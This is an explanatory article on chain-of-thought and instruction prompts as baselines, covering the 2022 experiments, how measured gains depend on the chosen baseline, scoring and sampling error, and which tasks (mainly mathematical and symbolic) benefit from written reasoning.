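# Chain-of-thought and instruction prompts as baselines: what they add to language model accuracy

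## What is a chain-of-thought prompt, and what is it compared with?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model (a program that produces text one fragment at a time, each fragment depending on everything before it) to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Google researchers introduced it under that name in January 2022, mainly for arithmetic word problems, and it has since become a standard point of comparison in research on prompts, the texts that a user sends to a model. Researchers who propose a new prompt usually compare it with either a plain instruction or a request to reason step by step, and the size of the improvement depends a good deal on which one they pick.

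A *chain-of-thought prompt* gets the model to write out reasoning steps before its answer. An *instruction prompt* states the task and the answer format without asking for reasoning. A *direct answer* gives the final answer with no written reasoning before it. Either kind of prompt can be *zero-shot*, with no worked examples, or *few-shot*, with a handful.

### One problem, four prompts

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? A young child could solve this problem. Here are four ways to give it to a model, each with a likely reply.

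| Prompt | What the model receives | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The problem and nothing else | From a model of 2022, a bare number, quite possibly wrong. From a model of 2026, a line or two of working, then 9 |
| Instruction prompt | "Solve this arithmetic problem. Reply with one number only," then the problem | A bare number: 9 from a recent model, less dependably from an old one |
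| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | The problem, then "Let's think step by step" | "They had 23 and used 20, which leaves 3. With 6 more they have 9." |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | One or more other problems with their working written out, then the problem | Working in the same style as the examples, ending in "The answer is 9" |

An ordinary few-shot prompt differs from the last row only in that its examples give answers without working. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the paper that named the technique, illustrates the difference with the apple problem. The example question in the prompt was about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. When the example gave only its answer, 11, the model answered 27 to the apple problem. When the example also showed the sum (5 balls, plus 6 from the cans), the model wrote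 out the subtraction and the addition and reached 9.

A current model will get the apples question right under all four prompts, but getting a direct answer from it has become harder. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) includes a recent Qwen model's reply to a question about dividing 10 by two thirds. The instruction was to give the final answer without any working, but the model explained reciprocals anyway. Researchers can therefore either ask for the answer alone and accept whatever the model returns (a requested baseline), or write the opening of the reply for the model and stop it a few words later (a forced baseline).

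### What the experiments of 2022 compared

The idea that written steps help predates chain-of-thought prompting. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) on thousands of solved school math problems. It solved 20.6% of new problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the final answer directly. But this approach required training the model on a large collection of written solutions.

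Wei and colleagues showed that a few worked examples in the prompt could raise a model's accuracy. They wrote eight solved problems by hand and placed the same eight before nearly every arithmetic question, once with the working and once with answers only. They tested five families of models: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's Codex. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school math problems, adding the working raised accuracy from 17.9% to 56.9% for the largest PaLM model (540 billion parameters), from 15.6% to 46.9% for the largest GPT-3 model, and from 19.7% to 63.1% for Codex.

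Chain-of-thought prompts lowered accuracy in some of the same experiments. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The researchers read the replies and judged that small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Easy questions left little room for improvement. On problems that take a single operation, the largest GPT-3 model scored 90.9% with answer-only examples and 88.8% with examples that included reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it dropped from 79.5% to 73.5%.

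Wei and colleagues tested which features of the worked examples mattered by altering them and rerunning the largest LaMDA model. Its GSM8K score was 6.5% with answer-only examples and 14.3% with full reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, so that the model produced extra text with no content, gave 6.4%. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, and showing only an equation gave 5.4%. So the steps had to be in words and come before the answer, and the gain did not come from length alone or from the model merely retrieving relevant knowledge. Who wrote the examples mattered less, with scores between 14.3% and 17.6% for three different writers.

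A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step," and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt is all of that text followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is," and the model fills in the number. The baseline skips the reasoning stage and follows the question directly with "The answer (arabic numerals) is."

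They tested 17 models on 12 sets of questions. In the main runs, with the instruction-trained GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith (600 multi-step arithmetic problems) and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The largest PaLM model improved similarly on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%. Accuracy did not reliably improve on the two commonsense sets. The exact wording of the phrase mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" on its own reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." reached 18.8%, about the same as with no phrase.

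In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw gains from chain-of-thought only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and concluded that the ability emerges with scale. That threshold does not hold for later models. The 29 downloadable models in the main panel of Ariel and colleagues have at most 35 billion parameters each, yet the one-third that benefited most gained an average of 68.9 points on GSM8K over a baseline that asked for only the answer.

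### Gain is a difference between two accuracies

Comparing those numbers requires care because the two teams used different baselines. Wei and colleagues compared chain-of-thought with examples that contained only answers, while Kojima and colleagues compared it mainly with a bare answer cue. Neither team's main baseline was a clear instruction with a stated answer format, which is probably what a practitioner would write today.

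The *baseline* is the prompt or condition whose accuracy one subtracts. The *gain* is what remains:

gain = accuracy under the method − accuracy under the baseline

The result is in percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 40% is a gain of 30 points. Such a rise is sometimes described in abstracts as a fourfold improvement, which is also correct.

Kojima and colleagues happen to report enough to show how much the subtraction matters. Their step-by-step prompt scored 40.7% on GSM8K with text-davinci-002. The same model scored 10.4% with the answer cue and 15.6% with eight answer-only examples. So:

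- over the answer cue, the gain is 40.7 − 10.4 = 30.3 points;
- over the answer-only examples, it is 40.7 − 15.6 = 25.1 points.

The chain-of-thought replies are identical in both lines. The gain is much smaller when the baseline is itself a chain-of-thought prompt. Eight examples with full reasoning scored 48.7%, which is 33.1 points above the answer-only examples but only 8.0 points above "Let's think step by step." The baseline matters in the same way for prompt search, an automated procedure that proposes prompts, scores them on examples and keeps the best. A search that ends at 48.7% can show a large or small gain, depending on the prompt it is compared with.

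The wording of the answer cue can determine whether a chain-of-thought prompt shows a gain. Kojima and colleagues tested both conditions with two cues on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. With "The answer (Yes or No) is," the baseline scored 12.7% and chain-of-thought 54.8%, a gain of 42.1 points. With "The answer is," the baseline scored 54.3% and chain-of-thought 52.3%, a loss of 2.0 points. Because 12.7% is far below chance on yes/no questions, most of those baseline replies most likely contained no "yes" or "no" for the scoring program to find. If so, the 42.1-point gain was an artifact of answer formatting.

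### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Seven of them supply most of the evidence on what prompts add.

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues reckoned that a bright middle-school student could solve them all.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems, from prealgebra to precalculus, which OpenAI researchers drew from the larger MATH dataset, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Strong models have almost exhausted it: Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists a top score of 99.4%, for GPT-5.
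- BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks, such as working out dates or evaluating true/false expressions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains the selection: out of more than 200 tasks, these were ones on which the best model of the time still scored below the average human rater. Leading models have since passed 90%.
- MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, law and medicine among them, with multiple-choice questions that *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) took from freely available sources such as practice exams. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) puts the test set at about 14,000 questions with four options each.
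- GPQA has 448 expert-level questions, also with four options. Many studies use only its Diamond subset of 198.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has 113,000 questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In its "distractor" version the model receives ten articles, of which only two hold the facts it needs, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) describes.
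- BoolQ is a reading test made of yes/no questions that people asked of their own accord. Always giving the commoner answer scores 62%, and human annotators score 90%, as Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, report.

### How a reply becomes right or wrong

GSM8K, MATH-500 and HotpotQA take free-form answers, so a program has to find the number or phrase in the model's reply and compare it with the reference. For arithmetic, Kojima and colleagues simply took the first number after the answer cue, so they counted "probably 375 and 376" as 375. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice, so the program only has to find a letter. On the multiple-choice sets in their experiments, such as CommonsenseQA, Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter that matched an option.

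A reply can thus contain the right answer and still score zero. Ariel and colleagues asked every model to put its final answer in a box, then scored the replies in two ways: by a strict rule that accepted only the required format, and by content. One large Qwen model, asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies, and the strict rule would have marked all of those wrong. Human raters checked 215 replies on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard that failed the strict rule but passed on content, and judged 98.1% of them correct. An instruction prompt that only specifies the answer format can therefore raise measured accuracy without making the model any better at the task.

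Guessing is the other complication. On a free-form arithmetic question a blind guess almost never succeeds. When Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K replies with correct final answers, they found at most two that had got there by luck. With four options, luck is worth 25%. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

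If a model can solve *k* = 40% of MMLU questions and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is 55%, and at *k* = 50% it is 62.5%. A prompt that lets the model solve ten more questions in every hundred raises its MMLU accuracy by 7.5 points, so the same improvement looks smaller on MMLU than on GSM8K.

### Sampling error

An accuracy score is an estimate. The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all those that somebody could have written, and another sample of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and it answers *n* independent questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

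√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

and about 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. In percentage points:

| True accuracy | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ± 6.9 | ± 3.1 |
| 70% | ± 6.4 | ± 2.8 |
| 90% | ± 4.2 | ± 1.9 |

Five times as many questions cut the error by a bit more than half. Making the model's replies repeatable does not reduce it. Kojima and colleagues always took the most likely next fragment of text, so a second run would have given identical replies, but the score would still depend on which questions were in the set.

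A gain is the difference between two scores, so it includes the sampling error of both. If the two prompts are tested on different sets of 200 questions and both score around 50%, the uncertainty on the gain is about ± 9.8 points. Researchers normally reduce this uncertainty by giving both prompts the same questions, so that only the questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gain. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, only the new prompt gets 20 right, only the baseline gets 10 right, and the two have the same outcome on the other 170. The gain is 5 points with a 95% interval of roughly ± 5.3, so the true gain could be zero. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval narrows to ± 2.4 and the gain is fairly secure. Ariel and colleagues gave a commercial model the same 398 MATH-500 questions under eight versions of each prompt and measured a gain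 of 2.7 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.9.

The headline results of 2022 easily meet this standard, because a gain of thirty points on 1,319 questions is more than ten times the error on either score. The small differences in the same papers are less certain. On AddSub, a set of 395 easy sums, Kojima and colleagues measured 72.2% with the answer cue and 69.6% with step-by-step reasoning, and rightly treated the two as equivalent. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a three-point gain there is six more correct answers.

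## On which tasks does reasoning step by step raise accuracy, and why?

Chain-of-thought prompts raise accuracy mostly on mathematics, formal logic and other problems that a computer program could solve by following rules. The broadest evidence comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025), which pools the results of 110 earlier papers and adds a large experiment. Sprague, Yin and colleagues wanted to test the belief, which they thought many researchers held, that reasoning step by step beats a direct answer on nearly every question that needs reasoning, from algebra to everyday life.

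### The published comparisons

Sprague and colleagues began with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answers on the same model and questions. These 110 papers gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best one on each side so that one weak baseline among several would not inflate the gain. They left out methods that call the model many times or give it tools.

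Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three groups, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. Across all other tasks, from translation to reading comprehension, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because a chain-of-thought reply uses far more computation than a direct answer, and the same computation could be used to generate several direct answers and combine them.

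Some tasks outside the three groups also showed large gains, but many of them contain a hidden calculation. The largest gains came on BIG-Bench Hard, where one task gives a list of walking directions and the model must count steps to find where the walker ends up. Each item in the moral-scenarios part of MMLU, which looks like a test of ethical judgment, asks two separate questions and requires one combined answer. Nobody has explained the few remaining exceptions this way.

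### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Pooled results depend on the baseline each paper used, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets under matched prompts. The models dated from 2023 or 2024 and ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers checked that the models answered directly when prompted to. In those replies the answer began, on average, within the first 70 characters, compared with several hundred for most chain-of-thought replies. Newer models are less likely to answer directly when told to, and Ariel and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline can change the measured gain considerably.

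| Kind of question | Examples | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard, formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, school science | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Law-school admission tests, short mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, everyday physics | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

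These are averages over all 14 models, prompted without worked examples. Adding worked examples changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which datasets benefited. A ceiling effect does not explain the small gains in the lower rows, since the models still got about 40% of soft reasoning questions wrong and had plenty of room to improve.

The average gain on the mathematical sets is probably an underestimate because it includes GPQA. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA with either prompt, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored this low, which suggests a fault in the test set-up. Whatever the cause, scores at chance level cannot show a gain. Without GPQA, the average gain on the three remaining mathematical sets is about 37 points. On GSM8K alone, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.5% to 85.4%.

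Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if there is a natural and widely accepted formal system for solving it, as there is for arithmetic. They treat this as a matter of degree. In some of their mysteries, the murderer must have motive, means and opportunity, which is a logical rule set within a story. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these from 70.8% to 87.6%. One CommonsenseQA question asks where on a river one could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is "a waterfall", but no agreed formal system leads to it. GPT-4o did slightly worse on that dataset when it reasoned first (86.5% against 87.3%).

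The researchers also tested whether the gains in the lower three rows could be due to chance. Under a strict threshold that accounted for 182 comparisons, 59 gains were statistically significant, 26 of them on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. The wording of the prompt made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B, which had much the same accuracy on seven datasets with four common step-by-step phrasings. In contrast, small changes in wording had shifted the accuracy of the model that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 by tens of points.

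### The equals sign

The subjects in MMLU differ so much that an average over the whole test hides much of the variation. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the words of questions and replies to predict when a chain-of-thought prompt would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The presence of an equals sign in the question or the model's written reasoning predicted this as well as the whole classifier did.

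They then split each model's gain into the part from questions with an equals sign and the part from questions without one. The table below shows the averages over the 14 models. The last column divides each group's contribution by its share of the questions.

| Test | Group | Share of questions | Contribution to overall gain | Gain within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | With "=" | 10% | 2.1 points | about 21 points |
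| MMLU | Without "=" | 90% | 1.6 points | about 2 points |
| MMLU Pro | With "=" | 42% | 10.4 points | about 25 points |
| MMLU Pro | Without "=" | 58% | 1.3 points | about 2 points |

Reasoning step by step adds almost nothing, on average, to a model's accuracy on MMLU history questions, but it adds a great deal on physics calculations. MMLU Pro shows a larger overall gain than MMLU mainly because four times as many of its questions involve equations.

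Sprague and colleagues say that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the MMLU gain. That is near the top of the range across models, and the average is 57%. For the two weakest models, most of the gain came from questions without an equals sign, including 5.4 of the 6.0 points for Llama 2 7B. The equals sign is also hard to use for deciding in advance which questions need step-by-step reasoning, because it often appears only in the reasoning itself.

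### Planning a solution and carrying it out

To solve a word problem, a model has to decide which calculations to do and then do them. Sprague and colleagues separated these steps into a *plan* and its *execution*. In one of their problems, Courtney reports a crowd of 48 and Kelly replies that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is a short computer program, in effect "attendance = 48 / 1.2", and the execution is working out that this equals 40. For logic problems, the plan is a list of formal statements about who or what has which property.

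Five conditions followed from this. The model could answer directly, reason in the usual way, write a plan and then answer at once, or write a plan and work through it step by step. In the fifth condition the model wrote the plan and ordinary software carried it out: a Python interpreter for mathematics, an automated theorem prover for logic. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent:

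| Condition | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (logic) | FOLIO (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then answer at once | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then work through it | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Plan, then software | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, the plan alone raised accuracy by 3 points, and working through it in writing added another 52. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from carrying out the plan. This agrees with Wei and colleagues (2022), who found that worked examples showing only an equation did not raise accuracy.

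How much software improves on chain-of-thought depends on how hard the steps are to execute. It gave no advantage on GSM8K, because Llama 3.1 70B already did small sums almost perfectly. On GSM8K-Hard, which has the same questions with larger numbers, software scored 20 points higher than chain-of-thought, and on ContextHub it scored 24 points higher. It scored slightly lower on FOLIO, partly because 17% of the model's formal statements contained errors that kept the theorem prover from running them, and the researchers replaced those answers with guesses. For the smaller Mistral 7B, 47% of the statements had such errors.

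Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is a poor but universal substitute for a symbolic solver. It is a poor substitute for calculations with long numbers and for strict deduction, but it already matched a solver on school arithmetic.

### Why written steps help

The models in these experiments are transformers. In one pass, a transformer sends the text through a fixed stack of processing layers and produces one token (a word or part of a word). Each layer can use results from earlier layers, but later layers cannot send results back during the same pass. In one pass, a transformer can do an enormous number of computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

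Writing a token gets around the limit. The next pass processes that token from the first layer onward, so the model can use a result that took all its layers to compute as input to another full pass. It can therefore spread a problem with many dependent steps over many passes.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this. They counted the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a model can perform between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the upper bound is

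11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the longest text the model accepts, that comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 20 operations to the chain, so a longer question gives the model hardly any extra room for sequential work. A longer *answer* does, because every token in it opens another pass. The bound is generous, since no model uses all those operations for useful arithmetic, and it applies to standard transformers. A design that carries hidden results from one token to the next would have a much higher one.

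### A calculation with five dependent steps

Take the number 3, square it, keep the last two digits, and do this five times in all. In writing:

1. 3 × 3 = 9
2. 9 × 9 = 81
3. 81 × 81 = 6561, keep 61
4. 61 × 61 = 3721, keep 21
5. 21 × 21 = 441, keep 41

A model that writes this out gets at least one full pass through its layers for each squaring, and usually several, because each line takes many tokens. On line 4 it only needs to read "61" and multiply. If it must answer "41" straight away, it has to do all five squarings in order within a single pass. If each squaring took a quarter of the layers, the fifth would not fit.

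Compare adding up eight numbers. That also looks like seven steps, but they need not wait for one another: add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last pair, and three rounds suffice. Repeated squaring offers no such arrangement, because the fourth square cannot start until the third exists. (With two-digit numbers a model could simply memorise the answer for every possible start. With numbers of a hundred digits it could not.)

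*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem *serial* when it needs more successive steps as it grows, and lists mathematical question answering among the examples. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems in one pass, all of them easy to do in parallel. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit with *T* components can. In the paper's experiments on repeated squaring and similar tasks, written steps raised accuracy greatly, most of all in transformers with few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, but much more on sequential problems if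 it grows in proportion to the problem's length.

Such proofs show what a transformer *could* compute with ideal settings, not what a trained model does with a given prompt. To learn that, one can test how well models do without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That length had doubled roughly every 373 days, about half as fast as the 182-day doubling time in a well-known estimate for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. The researchers infer that written reasoning has supplied most of the progress since GPT-4. The inference is plausible, but the 95% interval for their doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182,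 and the two estimates rest on different tasks. Models have also kept getting better at working without written steps, with GPT-6 Astra well ahead of GPT-5.5.

This account fits the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found. In arithmetic and formal deduction, each step uses the results of earlier ones, whereas the waterfall question depends on a single connection that a model either makes or doesn't. The account also explains why gains are modest on StrategyQA, whose questions chain several simple facts together. Each step is easy enough that a model can do several in one pass.

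### Benefits and costs

If written steps only ever added computing room, more of them would always help. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, offer a theory in which each step also brings a risk. They picture a chain of thought as a rule that turns a hard question into a series of easier ones, with the model answering each in turn. Their example is 7 × 26:

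1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

Reasoning step by step helps because it breaks an unfamiliar question into steps closer to the model's training data. The product 7 × 26 may never have appeared in training, but single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition are familiar. Working in steps also reduces what the model has to store, because multiplying long numbers directly requires learning a far larger table of results.

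The cost is that a mistake changes every later question. Suppose the model answers 15 on line 1. Line 2 becomes 10 × 15 = 150, and line 4 becomes 150 + 42 = 192. The model adds correctly and still gets the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error of the whole chain is at most the sum of two parts:

- the error the model would make on the *last* question if everything before it had gone right;
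- the extra error from arriving at the wrong last question.

The first part shrinks as the chain leads to more familiar questions. The second depends on how much each mistake changes the final answer. In the example, an error of 1 on line 1 changes the final answer by 10, while an error of 1 on line 3 changes it by 1.

Two quantities govern the spread. One is how much the model's answer can change when a question changes a little. The other is how much the next question can change when the earlier questions and answers change a little. Call their product *r*. In the simplest case, over a chain of *K* steps, the worst-case error grows in proportion to

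(1 − *r*^(*K* − 1)) / (1 − *r*)

or to *K* − 1 when *r* is exactly 1. Working the formula through gives:

| *r* | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 75 | about 4,400 |

If each step multiplies earlier mistakes by a factor below 1, the mistakes fade, and a long chain ends with little more error than a short one. At a factor of 1 they add up steadily, and above 1 they compound. Zhang and colleagues also show that if nothing limits the effect of a small change, the error can be arbitrarily large, even for a model whose individual answers are all extremely close to correct.

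This helps explain why the small GPT-3 model did worse with reasoning in 2022. Its individual steps were so unreliable that dividing the problem gave it more chances to go wrong. For questions like the waterfall one, no rule breaks the problem into parts that the model knows better, so splitting it has little benefit to offset the drawbacks. This is an interpretation of the theory, though, and its proofs don't establish it for real models. The formulas give worst cases, and they assume a fixed number of steps and a model that always gives the same reply to the same text. They also assume that somebody has already supplied a correct way to split the question, whereas a model that reasons on request must find its own, so the theory covers what Sprague and colleagues call execution but not planning.

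### Does the model follow the argument?

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested whether models reach their answers by following the reasoning they write. They had one model write its reasoning for a question, called a rationale. They then altered the rationale, placed it in the context of a second model (sometimes another copy of the first) as if that model had written it, and asked the second model for the final answer.

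They used eight pairings of recent Qwen and Gemma models. One alteration shuffled the sentences. Another shuffled all the words. A third cut the text into three-word blocks and shuffled the blocks. The results for one pairing, in per cent, cover MMLU Pro, a set of medical exam questions and a set of hard competition mathematics:

| What the answering model receives | MMLU Pro | MedQA | MATH-Hard |
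|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 49.8 | 74.1 | 12.0 |
| Rationale, all words shuffled | 66.3 | 83.6 | 33.3 |
| Rationale, three-word blocks shuffled | 75.9 | 86.6 | 57.8 |
| Rationale, sentences shuffled | 79.2 | 87.5 | 68.8 |
| Rationale intact | 79.7 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

Shuffling the sentences broke the argument's logical order but lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, which is within sampling error. In four of the eight pairings on MATH-Hard, the shuffled version scored slightly higher. Single words in random order still produced over half of the gain on MMLU Pro and about a third of it on MATH-Hard.

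Wang and Wei deleted every sentence such as "so the answer is C" from the multiple-choice rationales, and accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the second model was not merely copying a stated answer. When they removed text from the end bit by bit, accuracy fell smoothly, with no sudden drop at a conclusion. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6 to 8% of the time. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic brought almost no gain, so the rationale supplies more than relevant vocabulary. They think the useful evidence is in short groups of neighbouring words spread throughout the text.

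Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write long rationales without being asked to. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.9% with the lines of the rationale shuffled and 91.3% with the text intact. Replacing every letter with a blank symbol did not lower accuracy, but replacing every digit reduced it to zero. Their abstract gives the loss from shuffling lines as less than half a point, but the three models lost between 2 and 10 points on the programming tests, presumably because the order of lines in a program carries meaning.

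Copying played a larger part in their experiment. When they blanked out every occurrence of the correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. The two findings are compatible. Wang and Wei removed only the sentences that announced a choice, and a model given four or more options can often use the remaining evidence to pick one. An AIME answer is a whole number up to 999, without options to choose from, and the model had to give it immediately.

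### Using a rationale and producing one

Both experiments show that a model can extract an answer from a finished rationale without following its steps in order. Neither shows that order is unimportant while a model is *writing* the rationale, and both teams say that they did not study that stage. A model had already written the text in sequence, with each result available to the next step, before the researchers shuffled it. If the five lines of the squaring example were shuffled, they would still include "21 × 21 = 441, keep 41", which nobody could have written before knowing the 21.

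The limited evidence on written reasoning suggests that the order of the steps matters. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes models trained on worked solutions whose steps the researchers had shuffled. These models wrote long replies with more of the usual phrases of reasoning than a model trained on correctly ordered solutions, but their accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further the more steps were shuffled. These results concern training and may not apply to prompting an already trained model.

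Chen and colleagues hope that models might one day generate the parts of a rationale in parallel, since their order does not matter to the reader. That could work for adding the pairs in a long sum, or for computing 7 × 2 and 7 × 6, but not for repeated squaring, where each line depends on the number on the line above.

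## What does it add to reading and domain-knowledge questions, and when does it do harm?

Questions about a text, a fact or a professional field seldom need a long series of dependent calculations, so a chain-of-thought prompt should add little to them. Sprague and colleagues measured an average gain of about 2 points on the MMLU questions that involve no equation. Some gains and losses are larger, depending on whether the model is given a passage containing the answer, has to recall the answer, or has to recall something and apply it to a case.

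### One question of each kind

When the answer to a question is already in a text, written reasoning can steer a model to the right sentence, but it cannot add information the text lacks, and each extra sentence is another chance for the model to drift from the text. For example, a hospital note that reads "Pneumonia in 2019, resolved. Admitted today with a broken wrist" contains everything the model needs to tell whether the patient has pneumonia now, including the date. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases in which models treated a patient's past conditions as current ones.

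To answer "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?", a model has to recall a name it learned in training, because the name can't be deduced. Written reasoning can still help it retrieve the name, for instance by listing the first nine kings.

Now suppose a farm worker is drooling and has pinpoint pupils after spraying insecticide. Should the doctor give atropine or neostigmine? This takes several recalled facts and a chain that connects them:

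1. The symptoms and the insecticide point to organophosphate poisoning.
2. Organophosphates block the enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, so it builds up.
3. Atropine blocks the effect of acetylcholine, so it helps.
4. Neostigmine blocks the same enzyme as the poison, so it makes things worse.

Writing out the reasoning lets the model use each fact in the next step. But if it gets neostigmine's effect wrong, careful reasoning will lead it to the wrong drug.

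### When the answer is in the text

Wu and colleagues tested 95 models on 87 clinical tasks in nine languages, using texts from health records, case reports and online consultations. They compared a prompt that asked for only the final answer with one that asked the model to work step by step first. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 models scored lower and 13 scored higher, ten of them by less than a point.

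| Model | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, built-in reasoning on | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, built-in reasoning off | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 | 36.2 |

These scores average accuracy on some tasks with measures of overlap between the reply and a reference text on others, so they are not percentages of correct answers. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, because it stayed the same across four rewordings of both prompts on four models.

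It is less clear that reasoning caused the loss. The baseline prompt was only a request for a bare answer, and some models in the panel, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason at length anyway. In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. Qwen3-8B has two rows because users can switch its built-in reasoning on and off. With the answer-only prompt, it scored 6 points higher with reasoning on, and five other Qwen3 models also scored higher that way. So some reasoning before the answer seems to help with clinical text, and the loss comes from asking for more of it in the reply. Part of the loss may come from formatting. Wu and colleagues limited one analysis to models that gave valid step-by-step replies more than 90% of the time, so some models evidently fell short of that.

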